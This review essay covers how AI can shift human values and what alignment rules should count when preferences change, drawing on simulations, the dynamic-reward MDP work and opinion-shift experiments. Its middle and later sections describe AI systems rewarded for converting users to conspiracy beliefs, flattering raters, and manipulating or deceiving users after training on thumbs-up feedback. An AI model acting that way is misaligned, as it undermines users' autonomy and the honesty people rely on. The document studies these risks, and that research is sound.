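As the user learns from experience, her values move *w* times the remaining distance towards the best set. They also move towards the assistant's record, by α times their distance from it. Suppose a woman thinks people should stay near their parents, but the jobs in her town disappear. Experience might make her more open to leaving, while an assistant that remembers her old opinions keeps giving her reasons to stay. The model also includes small random changes and a pull towards the average values of people she knows.

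If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the record trails her values by *v*/λ and pulls her back by α*v*/λ at each step. Her own learning has to make up for that pull as well as for the change in conditions. She therefore ends up behind by

(α + λ) / (λ × *w*) steps

The table applies the model's equations to its default settings, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, leaving out random changes and other people.

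| Assistant's pull on its user (α) | How far she trails steady change | Time to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 80 steps |

In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues changed the best values suddenly at step 30 and followed two groups until step 150. The group with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while the group with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted. The researchers call this persistent, but the equations above show that the second group would recover after a long delay. People in that group kept using their assistants throughout because use in the model depends on how closely a person and their assistant agree, and they still agreed closely on values that no longer suited conditions.

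Delays could also spread to society. In another version of the model, conditions depend partly on what people value, as when voters' opinions affect laws. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people respond to conditions, society changes half as fast as it would under outside forces alone. With assistants pulling at 0.5, it changes a seventh as fast as it would under those forces alone.

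The researchers call α "alignment strength", which makes the result sound more damaging to alignment than it is. They acknowledge that the term is unusual and that α could be seen as a kind of AI influence. An assistant could represent its user's values accurately and act on them without pulling her back towards her old ones. The simulation shows the harm such a pull would do, but it doesn't show that well-aligned assistants would exert one.

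The model also assumes that changing with conditions is good. Suppose a government takes away a minority's legal rights, and life becomes easier for people who stop objecting. Under the model, those people have adapted well, and an assistant that reminds one of them of her old principles is holding her back. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that anchoring people to their earlier values could protect them from some harmful shifts.

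They propose that an assistant reduce its pull and update its record faster when its user's values don't fit current conditions. In their simulation, reducing the pull alone wasn't enough, because the outdated record drew people back once the pull returned. The researchers say the assistant would also need some indirect measure of which values suit the conditions. Even if this worked, the AI would be adjusting to people. They conclude that people should remain free to develop their own views. This is an argument against freezing values, but it doesn't support Zeng and colleagues' claim that values should keep pace with AI.

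### A two-way process with a warning attached

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, also reject fixing values once and for all. They reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment is an ongoing process of identifying values, putting them into practice and checking the results. The values that matter can change within minutes, as when a care robot leaves a patient to speak to a relative, while a society's values may take decades or centuries to change. For example, a man whose honour was threatened was once expected to fight a duel. Duelling is now illegal in many countries, though people still understand honour as a value.

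McKinlay and colleagues call value alignment "two-way" because people and AI will adapt to each other. But they hope that AI will adapt to human values, and they warn of "humans deviating away from their own ideal values". Among other things, they worry that relying on AI could make people worse at moral judgement, which is called moral deskilling. For example, a manager who has software write every difficult message to her staff might become slower to notice when someone needs kindness.

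They recommend "value checks" for people as well as AI, but don't explain how to find out what someone's ideal values are. Neither a person's present values nor her earlier ones are a reliable guide to her ideal values, as with the hiring manager who came to look down on career gaps.

The review points out, as Zeng and colleagues mostly do not, that an AI system usually acts for somebody, so a person's conflict with an AI may really be a conflict with whoever the AI acts for. For example, when Ewan accommodates the phone line, he is accommodating the bank.

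### When is a change in values legitimate?

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. To apply this, developers still need a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

Some apparent changes in a person's values are discoveries, as when someone tries swimming, loves it, and so learns something about what she already enjoys. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this from genuine value change, in which there may be no settled preference to discover. Formal models such as the one in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) can represent value change, but someone still has to decide whether it is legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI should follow a person's new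 moral judgement if she has thought it through, but perhaps not if she has stopped considering relevant information. Applying this requires knowing why she changed her mind.

**Adaptive preferences.** If the bank waits five years to offer Ewan a line with human staff, his choice may not show whether he is happy with the automated one. Suppose he says by then that he never wanted to talk to a person, and he doesn't switch. He may have formed what the philosopher Jon Elster calls an adaptive preference, by coming to want only what was available.

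Elster's own example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If all that matters is giving individuals what they want, keeping the grapes from him does no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

But adapting to limits can also be wise. A runner with a ruined knee might deliberately learn to love swimming, which Elster calls character planning and doesn't condemn. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) finds that Elster has no clear way to distinguish the runner's change from the fox's. People develop most of their preferences without planning to, so the fact that the fox's change was unconscious isn't enough to set it apart.

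Colburn answers that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he recognised that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. The runner knows why she took up swimming and can still love it. AI developers can use this as a warning sign, since an influence that would stop working if users understood it is probably illegitimate. But people are good at finding new reasons for what they already think, so Ewan might keep his preference even after learning its history.

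**Aspiration** is the effort to acquire a value one doesn't yet have. Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory* gives the example of someone who decides to learn to appreciate classical music. She can't yet hear what is good about it, so her present tastes can't fully explain why she keeps going to concerts that bore her. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that she is guided by the values of the person she is trying to become, which she understands only dimly at first. The new value is her own because she works to acquire it.

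Teachers can help with that work but can't do it for her. By this standard, an AI tutor that pointed out a returning melody would help her aspire. An app that secretly adjusted her playlists until she liked Brahms might produce the same taste, but she would have had no part in choosing it.

It can be hard to tell when someone is aspiring. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, imagines taking yoga classes and not knowing whether she is starting to enjoy them or only telling herself so because people are supposed to like yoga. Many harmless changes also involve no aspiration. Someone who gets up early to exercise may discover one day that she has become a morning person. And working to acquire a value doesn't make it good. Callard says no one can aspire to be a gangster, because being one has no real value. But then we have to decide which values are good before we can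 decide who is aspiring.

One possible test of a change in values is whether people endorse it, but their answer can depend on when they are asked. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) uses the example of parenthood, which can change a person's core values. Many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had, a preference they couldn't have held beforehand.

If people must approve a change in their values before it happens, they will judge it by their old values. A man who believes in duelling would refuse to become someone who lets an insult pass, so requiring prior approval would have blocked a change that most people now welcome. Callard objects that people can endorse only what they already value, so endorsement is a poor way to acquire new values.

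Approval afterwards has the opposite problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, a small change in how choices are presented, should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". But *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the objection that a nudge may pass this test just because it changed the person's values. A manipulative AI would pass most easily if its manipulation worked completely. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) adds that people may be happy with a life-changing choice whichever option they take. A couple might be glad they had a child, but just as glad if they hadn't, so their approval can't show which choice was better.

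Requiring approval both before and after would be safer, but it would still miss some cases. Colburn recounts Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to believe she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and disapproves of herself for it. Her upbringing produced the disapproval, so her reluctance may be more her own than the values behind the disapproval. Yet she might approve of becoming more obedient both before and after the change.

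A better test is to ask people, such as the hiring manager, whether they endorse both the result of a change and how it came about. Friedman's example shows that even this isn't conclusive, because someone can approve of her upbringing for reasons that her upbringing gave her. But this test lets people reject influences they didn't know about, which neither simpler test does.

### Do change, may change, should change

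The arguments for value change support three claims. The first is that human values do change, including when people use new technology. History supports this, and researchers have begun to measure how AI shifts opinions. But values can change for the worse, so the fact that they change is no reason to encourage change.

The second claim is that values may change, and that AI shouldn't stop people from revising theirs. The history of slavery and the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues both support this. Someone who accepts this claim can still judge each change by the reasons for it and by whether the person would endorse how it happened, without using the AI as the standard.

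The third claim, that human values should change to fit AI, is the only one that makes AI the standard. Shen and colleagues' phrase "evolve alongside AI systems" could express any of the three claims, and a reader who accepts the first could easily take the phrase as support for the third.

Zeng and colleagues could reply that their standard is the shared values of a future society, rather than human values or AI's. This would be fair if people could help design those values and could refuse them. However, they also say that human values need to change to keep pace with AI, which makes AI's development the standard for human values. And if success is measured by harmony, a population that had merely stopped objecting would count as a success.

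An AI can still give people good reasons to change their values. Suppose a town's AI planner points out that families are sleeping in cars, and residents decide that building homes matters more than leaving graves undisturbed. The families' situation would have been just as good a reason if a neighbour had pointed it out. If residents change their values only to match the planner's, they have no such reason, and they would have had to adopt different values if the town had bought a different planner.

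## What an AI is rewarded for when human preferences can move

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore all that and order her a burger. The assistant can't satisfy both requests. But if its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could instead soothe her worries about her health until she enjoys burgers without guilt. She would end up satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

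Micah Carroll and four colleagues at UC Berkeley open *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by asking what an AI would do if its developers rewarded it for satisfying someone whose preferences it could change. The answer depends on which of that person's preferences count. The researchers compare eight rules for deciding this and find problems with all of them.

### A reward function for each state of mind

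Engineers often describe a series of choices as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. For a robot vacuum cleaner, each state combines its position and the location of the dirt, and the actions are its possible moves. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action, and a reward function gives points at each step, such as one for each clean tile. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

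In an MDP, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which it can. They add the person's state of mind, written θ, and give each θ its own reward function R(θ). The transition probabilities become

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the world and a is the AI's action. One action can therefore change the world, the person, or both. The same event can also earn different points under different θs, so nobody can add up a total until someone decides which θ sets the score at each step.

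θ covers more than values. It includes anything that affects how a person evaluates what the AI does, such as her beliefs and moods, because current methods for learning rewards from people's behaviour can't separate these from her preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a change of belief, or no longer being hungry after breakfast, should count as a change in the reward function, but they leave the matter open. A result about θ is therefore not automatically a result about values.

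### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his original views whenever the AI does nothing. The AI's reward for each action depends on Bob's state of mind.

| | AI shows him conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −100 | +10 |
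| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The payoffs for doing nothing appear in an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical to Bob's.

Suppose the AI's reward at each step comes from the preferences Bob has at that moment. The AI loses 100 points for the first exposure because Bob still has his original preferences. It gains 100 points for each later exposure.

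| Horizon | Total for influencing Bob at every step | Total for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to convert him. Yet by his original preferences, three steps of influence are worth −300.

Making Bob's first objection stronger only delays this. If he scored the first exposure at −10,000, influencing him would still yield more total reward after 113 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person, because the gains continue after the one-time penalty.

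Adding Bob's scores from before and after his conversion assumes that a point means the same in both states of mind, which philosophers and economists dispute. One could argue that if becoming a conspiracy theorist would really be terrible for Bob, his original score should be low enough to outweigh however many steps follow. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

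This way of scoring can override even preferences that never change. Carroll and colleagues give numbers that would fit a customer who rates an assistant after each exchange. In her usual mood, she gives 5 points for plain service and 0 for flattery. Flattery puts her in a generous mood for the next exchange, when she gives 25 for plain service and 20 for flattery. She prefers plain service in both moods. But three plain exchanges earn 15 points, while two flattering exchanges followed by a plain one earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because flattery raises her later ratings.

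### Locking in the preferences someone started with

One remedy is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. The AI would then have no reason to convert him, because three steps of influence would earn −300 and doing nothing would earn +30.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences. Influence now earns +300 and doing nothing −300, so the AI keeps feeding him conspiracy theories. If he later stops believing them and asks the AI to stop, the policy that earns the most reward is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences every few months might not help, because if the AI has kept him believing the theories, he will probably repeat what he said last time.

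They also describe lock-in in a version of the *Overcooked* kitchen game in which people come to like whatever they do. A player starts out enjoying only delivering finished soups. If she puts one onion in a pot, she will enjoy adding onions as much as delivering soups and may start doing more of it. That would lower the robot's reward, which is still based on her original preference for delivering soups. The robot therefore has a reason to block her way to the onions, even when adding one would help the team. If the reward is based on her current preferences instead, the robot has a reason to block the plates until she learns to like adding onions, because each soup takes three onions but only one plate.

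Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can still reward it for changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he was a poet, he would hate it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points a step by the preferences he would then have. Some people will think it should at least help him start, since he accepted the unhappiness in advance. It is harder to defend continuing to encourage him for years after he has come to hate the work.

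### Eight rules for choosing whose score counts

The eight notions of alignment differ in which preferences determine the AI's reward. The table shows what the AI would do under each notion if Bob starts with his original preferences and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Notion | Preferences that set the score | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | The AI converts him | It pays to move him to preferences that score higher |
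| Final reward | Those he has at the end | The AI converts him | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | The AI leaves him alone | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had by then without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | The AI can't help him improve on how he would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | The AI leaves him alone | Often the AI can do nothing at all |
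| Myopic reward | Those he has now, counting only the next step | The AI leaves him alone | Influence that pays off at once still wins |
| Privileged reward | One set that designers consider correct | It depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | The AI leaves him alone | A single objecting set can block an action |

Final reward is the most permissive. It favours converting Bob even in a single step, because the converted Bob rates his conversion at +100, while the original Bob rates being left alone at only +10. Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this rule because raters judge an answer after reading it, so it could reward a model for winning over the rater by any means, including flattery. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time are closer to real-time reward. Both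 comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, because developers never specified what should happen when preferences change.

Under five of the rules, the AI leaves Bob alone, but under three of those five it would push Derek into poetry. Initial reward leads to this for the reason already given, natural shifts reward because Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the AI, and myopic reward because he wants to be one now.

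Myopic reward also encourages an AI to serve clickbait, because it counts only the next step. A user may enjoy a clickbait headline at first, then lose faith in everything the site recommends. An AI with a longer horizon will account for that later loss and avoid the clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also made converting Bob worthwhile, so developers can't remove unwanted influence just by making the horizon longer or shorter.

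The two remaining rules avoid these failures by forbidding a lot. Under constrained real-time reward, a person's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the AI. That defeats much of the purpose of a therapy chatbot, which people may use because they want to change.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", as a way to allow good influence. A policy qualifies only if

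expected total by R(θ) ≥ expected total for doing nothing by R(θ), for every θ the person could reach

The AI must choose a qualifying policy that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that remaining undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

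Few real cases are so clear. ParetoUD can rule out an action because of preferences that the person will never have. Suppose an AI could show Bob careful journalism, which he would like now but would hate if he were a conspiracy theorist. The rule could forbid this because he might have become one, even if he never does. Doing nothing is always allowed, since the rule only requires an option to be at least as good as doing nothing, and in many settings it is the only option allowed.

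### Why the numbers can't separate teaching from manipulation

In the appendix example with the same payoffs as Bob's, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she lies on the sofa scrolling through bad news. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once exercise has given her energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired.

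Diana's and Bob's cases differ only in their labels, so a rule that uses only states, actions, transitions and rewards must treat them alike. Many people would say that the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, and by that judgment the rule will get at least one case wrong. The same problem arises with a piano teacher who makes a reluctant pupil practise until she loves it. The pupil's first lesson and Bob's first conspiracy video could both score −100, and what follows could score +100 in both cases.

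One objection is that the model leaves out facts that matter, such as whether Bob came to believe false things or whether Diana hired the trainer herself. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could include such facts, and that designers can easily pick a suitable rule for one small example. They worry about general assistants, which could influence people's hobbies, politics and holidays all at once. Designers would have to anticipate what matters in each case and find a way to learn it from users.

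The DR-MDP also has no direct way to score a change from one θ to another. Diana can score a nudge, but not the change in what she wants that nudges caused. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting people score such changes. The model could then represent whether people endorse how a change came about. But the converted Bob, like the woman in Friedman's example, might approve of the influence that had shaped him.

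### What the model establishes

The DR-MDP is a conceptual result. Bob, Derek and Diana are invented, and the researchers chose their scores. Examples like these can show that a rule doesn't always work, but not how often real systems fail in this way. They also don't rule out a ninth rule that succeeds, though comparing Bob with Diana shows that any such rule would need more information than the DR-MDP contains.

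The model also assumes that researchers know every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it. This makes the negative result stronger, since real developers know far less. The assumption that an AI could do nothing is more of a problem, because it isn't obvious what doing nothing would mean for a news feed that must put something at the top.

Later work has looked for this kind of behaviour in language models. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes using reinforcement learning to increase the thumbs-up ratings that a safety-trained model received from users. The ratings rose, but the training also produced rare cases of manipulation and deception, including one involving a user whose methamphetamine addiction was recorded in the AI's memory. This supports the claim that rewarding approval can encourage manipulation. However, the ratings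 couldn't show whether anyone's preferences had changed, because a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the DR-MDP but reject the caution of ParetoUD. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so the task is to govern it. They describe alignment as a control problem in the engineering sense, where the system being steered changes over time and includes the person.

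Their model divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values. Alice's wish for a burger and her commitment to her health belong to different layers, and she can hold both preferences at once. In a DR-MDP, one reward function would have to combine them.

The model also separates the person's beliefs from her preferences, and the AI's actions from the design of the interface. At each step,

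P(next x, next θ, next b | x, θ, b, a, m)

gives the chances of what happens next. Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's layered preferences, b is her beliefs, a is the AI's action, and m is how the system presents information and options. Training determines a, while designers and institutions determine m. If a shopping assistant makes someone more impulsive, this separation lets researchers ask whether its recommendations did it or the large red "buy now" button.

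The AI's goal is to improve the person's true well-being over the whole period. Nobody can observe well-being directly, so the AI works from an estimate. Kanwal and Tran set five conditions, which they call meta-preferences, on how the AI may pursue this goal.

| Condition | What it requires | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI doesn't cause too much conflict between layers of preference | Σ γᵗ × (disagreement between layers at step t) ≤ ε₁ |
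| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't regret too much, looking back | Dissatisfaction with the whole period, judged by her final preferences ≤ ε₂ |
| Bounded influence | The AI doesn't move her preferences too far or too fast | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences don't grow | Expected error at the next step ≤ error now |
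| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | None given |

The factor γ is at most 1, so conflict in the distant future can count for less. Δ(t) is the distance between her expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under a baseline, another course of events that designers choose for comparison.

In Bob's case, much depends on the fourth condition, epistemic integrity. Reflective endorsement, like final reward, uses his final preferences, so he passes if he is content as a conspiracy theorist. He may well pass inner coherence too, since people can hold conspiracy theories without inner conflict. But if the theories are false, his factual errors have grown, and the AI has violated epistemic integrity. This condition is an improvement on the DR-MDP, which provides no way to distinguish Bob's false beliefs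 from Diana's new energy.

Alice's case is harder because Kanwal and Tran want practical goals to change to support deeper commitments, but their measure of coherence records only how much the layers disagree. An assistant could reduce the disagreement by helping her resist burgers or by wearing down her concern for her health. It could wear down that concern without telling her anything false, perhaps by changing the subject whenever she mentioned her cholesterol. She would end up coherent and satisfied, with no new factual errors. The condition on epistemic integrity deliberately leaves out moral disagreement, so it also wouldn't stop a tool from teaching a hiring manager to look down on people with career gaps, as long as the manager learned nothing untrue about them.

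The framework would then have to rely mainly on bounded influence, whose formula has problems. Kanwal and Tran say that δ limits the speed of change, but it limits how far the person is from the baseline at any step. Suppose designers measure someone's interest in politics from 0 to 1 and set δ at 0.2. An AI could move her by 0.2 in the first step and hold her there, or move her by 0.02 a step for ten steps. Both satisfy δ. The running total of her distance from the baseline is higher for the sudden change, at 2.0 over ten steps compared with 1.1, but a large enough budget B would permit both.

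The formula also compares averages. If an AI is equally likely to push a moderate voter to the far left or the far right, her expected position stays in the middle and the measured influence is zero. Designers could fix this by comparing the full range of outcomes. Like the budget in BiCA, the limit applies whether or not a change is for the better.

### Who sets the limits, and who checks them

Designers can apply the five conditions only after choosing values for ε₁, ε₂, B and δ, ways to measure disagreement and error, and a baseline. Kanwal and Tran call these choices "modeling decisions" and acknowledge that they involve moral commitments, but don't say who should make them. By default, the company that builds the system would make them, and it may profit from a generous budget.

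The baseline matters most because it largely determines what counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor. Δ would then be close to zero if the AI changed a pupil's interests as much as a good teacher would, but the same change could exceed the limit if the baseline were no tuition. Kanwal and Tran also warn against comparing with no intervention when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. These suggestions are sensible, but to follow them designers must already have decided that the influence is education or treatment, and the formula doesn't help them decide that.

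Checking that a system stays within such limits is harder than setting them. No one can observe preferences directly, so the system infers them from what the person does and says. If it infers them wrongly, it could break a limit while meeting them all by its own estimate. No one can observe how a particular person would have developed without the system, either. Researchers could compare a random group of users with a group of non-users, but this would show only an average effect, not whether the system had changed Alice. Finding that out would take a record from before she began using it, as with the hiring manager.

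Writing the limits down still lets a regulator ask a company why it set B where it did. The framework also avoids fitting people to AI, because developers adjust the AI's policy and interface, with the person's well-being as the standard.

In Kanwal and Tran's model, "meta-preferences" are restrictions that designers place on the AI, although the term suggests a person's own preferences about how her preferences should change. Her view enters mainly through the estimate of her well-being and her verdict at the end. Diana might want a trainer that pushes her far beyond the usual budget, and Alice might want an assistant that never influences her attitude to food, but the model doesn't include a step for asking them.

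## Evidence that using AI shifts opinions and values

Researchers invented the example of Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist, but experiments show that AI can change what real people think, often without their noticing. Most of these experiments measured opinions rather than values, and one that used a standard test of values followed people for only about half an hour.

### Opinions, moral judgements and values

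An opinion is about a particular issue, such as whether schools should use standardised tests. A moral judgement is a verdict on a particular case, such as a manager promoting her cousin. A value applies across situations, as the hiring manager's new view of career gaps might.

Opinions can change while values stay the same. Someone who cares about fairness might support standardised tests because every pupil sits the same paper, then turn against them when she learns how much wealthy families spend on coaching. She changed her mind because she still cares about fairness. So an experiment that shifts people's opinions about testing doesn't show that their values changed.

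In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people wrote a paragraph about a political proposal, then edited an AI-generated one until it reflected their opinion. Readers rated both paragraphs without knowing which one AI had drafted. This design can show that AI makes writers come across differently, even if they haven't changed their minds.

### Writing assistants that take sides

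*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment on whether a slanted writing assistant shifts its users' opinions on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden instructions made it favour one side, and participants could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them.

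People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Researchers often express such differences as an effect size:

d = (average with the assistant − average without it) / standard deviation

The effect was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. An effect of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile.

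Few participants noticed the slant. 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues didn't survey participants again, and thought the shift was probably temporary.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. They also moved further than people who had only read a list of the AI's arguments. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded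 participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see that individuals' views had shifted. Again, most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

In the first experiment, about 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. Measures of critical evaluation that count what people accept and reject would miss this shift, because someone who rejected every suggestion would look completely independent of the AI.

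*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. People often read suggestions before they had finished working out what they thought, so the suggestions gave them ideas to develop. They still felt fully in control because they could edit anything. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may also bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresh in mind. If the last is the main cause, the effect might fade within days, but the experiments didn't run long enough to tell.

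### Moral judgements two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shifts in moral judgments lasted. Fifty-three young people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated the same acts again.

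| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot avoided moral questions (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The design makes these figures harder to interpret. The chatbot always argued against the person's first rating, so it pushed high ratings down and low ones up. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway when people answer again, because they are partly due to chance. The comparison ratings started near the middle on average, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as an explanation, but having the chatbot sometimes push people further from the middle would have been a clearer test.

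Despite the title, the experiment measured judgements of particular acts. A person who had come to care less about fairness should also judge new cases more leniently, but nobody tested whether participants did. The overall shift in participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved had disappeared after two weeks, which also suggests a narrow effect.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people were unaware of the influence, though someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing with them. They also suggest that AI's influence may last longer than other people's, because earlier research found that conformity to a group fades in about three days. But those earlier experiments used different tasks. A proper comparison would have some participants discuss the same acts with a person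 trying just as hard to persuade them.

### A test of values, half an hour long

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI which way to shift people's views. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) instead told it not to influence them, and measured values with a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values.

The study's 200 American participants gave written advice on three dilemmas from real online posts. In one, a person must choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner is happier. After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people with various priorities and rated how similar each person was to them. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before giving advice. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending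 anything or promoting any values. The other 50 participants instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The questionnaire gave each person a score for personal focus (independence, pleasure, achievement and power) minus social focus (security, tradition and concern for others). The effect of chatting was

(change in score for those who chatted) − (change in score for those who read)

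For example, if the chatters' average score rose by 0.3 and the readers' fell by 0.1, the effect would be 0.4. The three chatbots' actual effects ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 points (d = 0.37 to 0.51), all towards personal focus. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the effects had almost disappeared.

Rahman and colleagues describe a shift that disappears by the next dilemma as a change in which values are active during a judgement. It isn't a change in values in Schwartz's sense, but it could still matter a great deal to someone who makes a decision, such as accepting a job, before the chat ends.

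The scores are also relative, so someone who rates ambition higher and changes no other answer will appear to care less about other people. Most of the shift came from achievement and power, so participants may not have become less concerned for others.

The experiment shows that talking with a chatbot had an effect that reading its summary didn't. It isn't known whether talking with a friend would have had the same effect, since a conversation about a job offer may well bring ambition to mind, whoever it is with. People's opinions of their chatbot didn't predict how much they shifted, so asking users how much they trust a system would be a poor way to find those it influences.

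### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence over a longer period. They built a general-purpose chatbot, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, though some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks.

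| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Extra votes for the chatbot's side, if there were a ballot | 1 percentage point (not statistically significant) | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert arguments had so little effect partly because they were rare. The researchers chose basic income because it is relevant to work, money and AI, and they added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings to bring it up. Even so, 40% of the people with the slanted chatbot never saw it mention basic income. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest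 and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about budgeting probably influences people much less than a conversation about the policy itself.

This helps in interpreting the writing experiments, where everyone had to write about the disputed topic while the assistant kept offering one side of it. They show what effect a slanted assistant can have when someone writes about an issue, but not how often people write about such issues.

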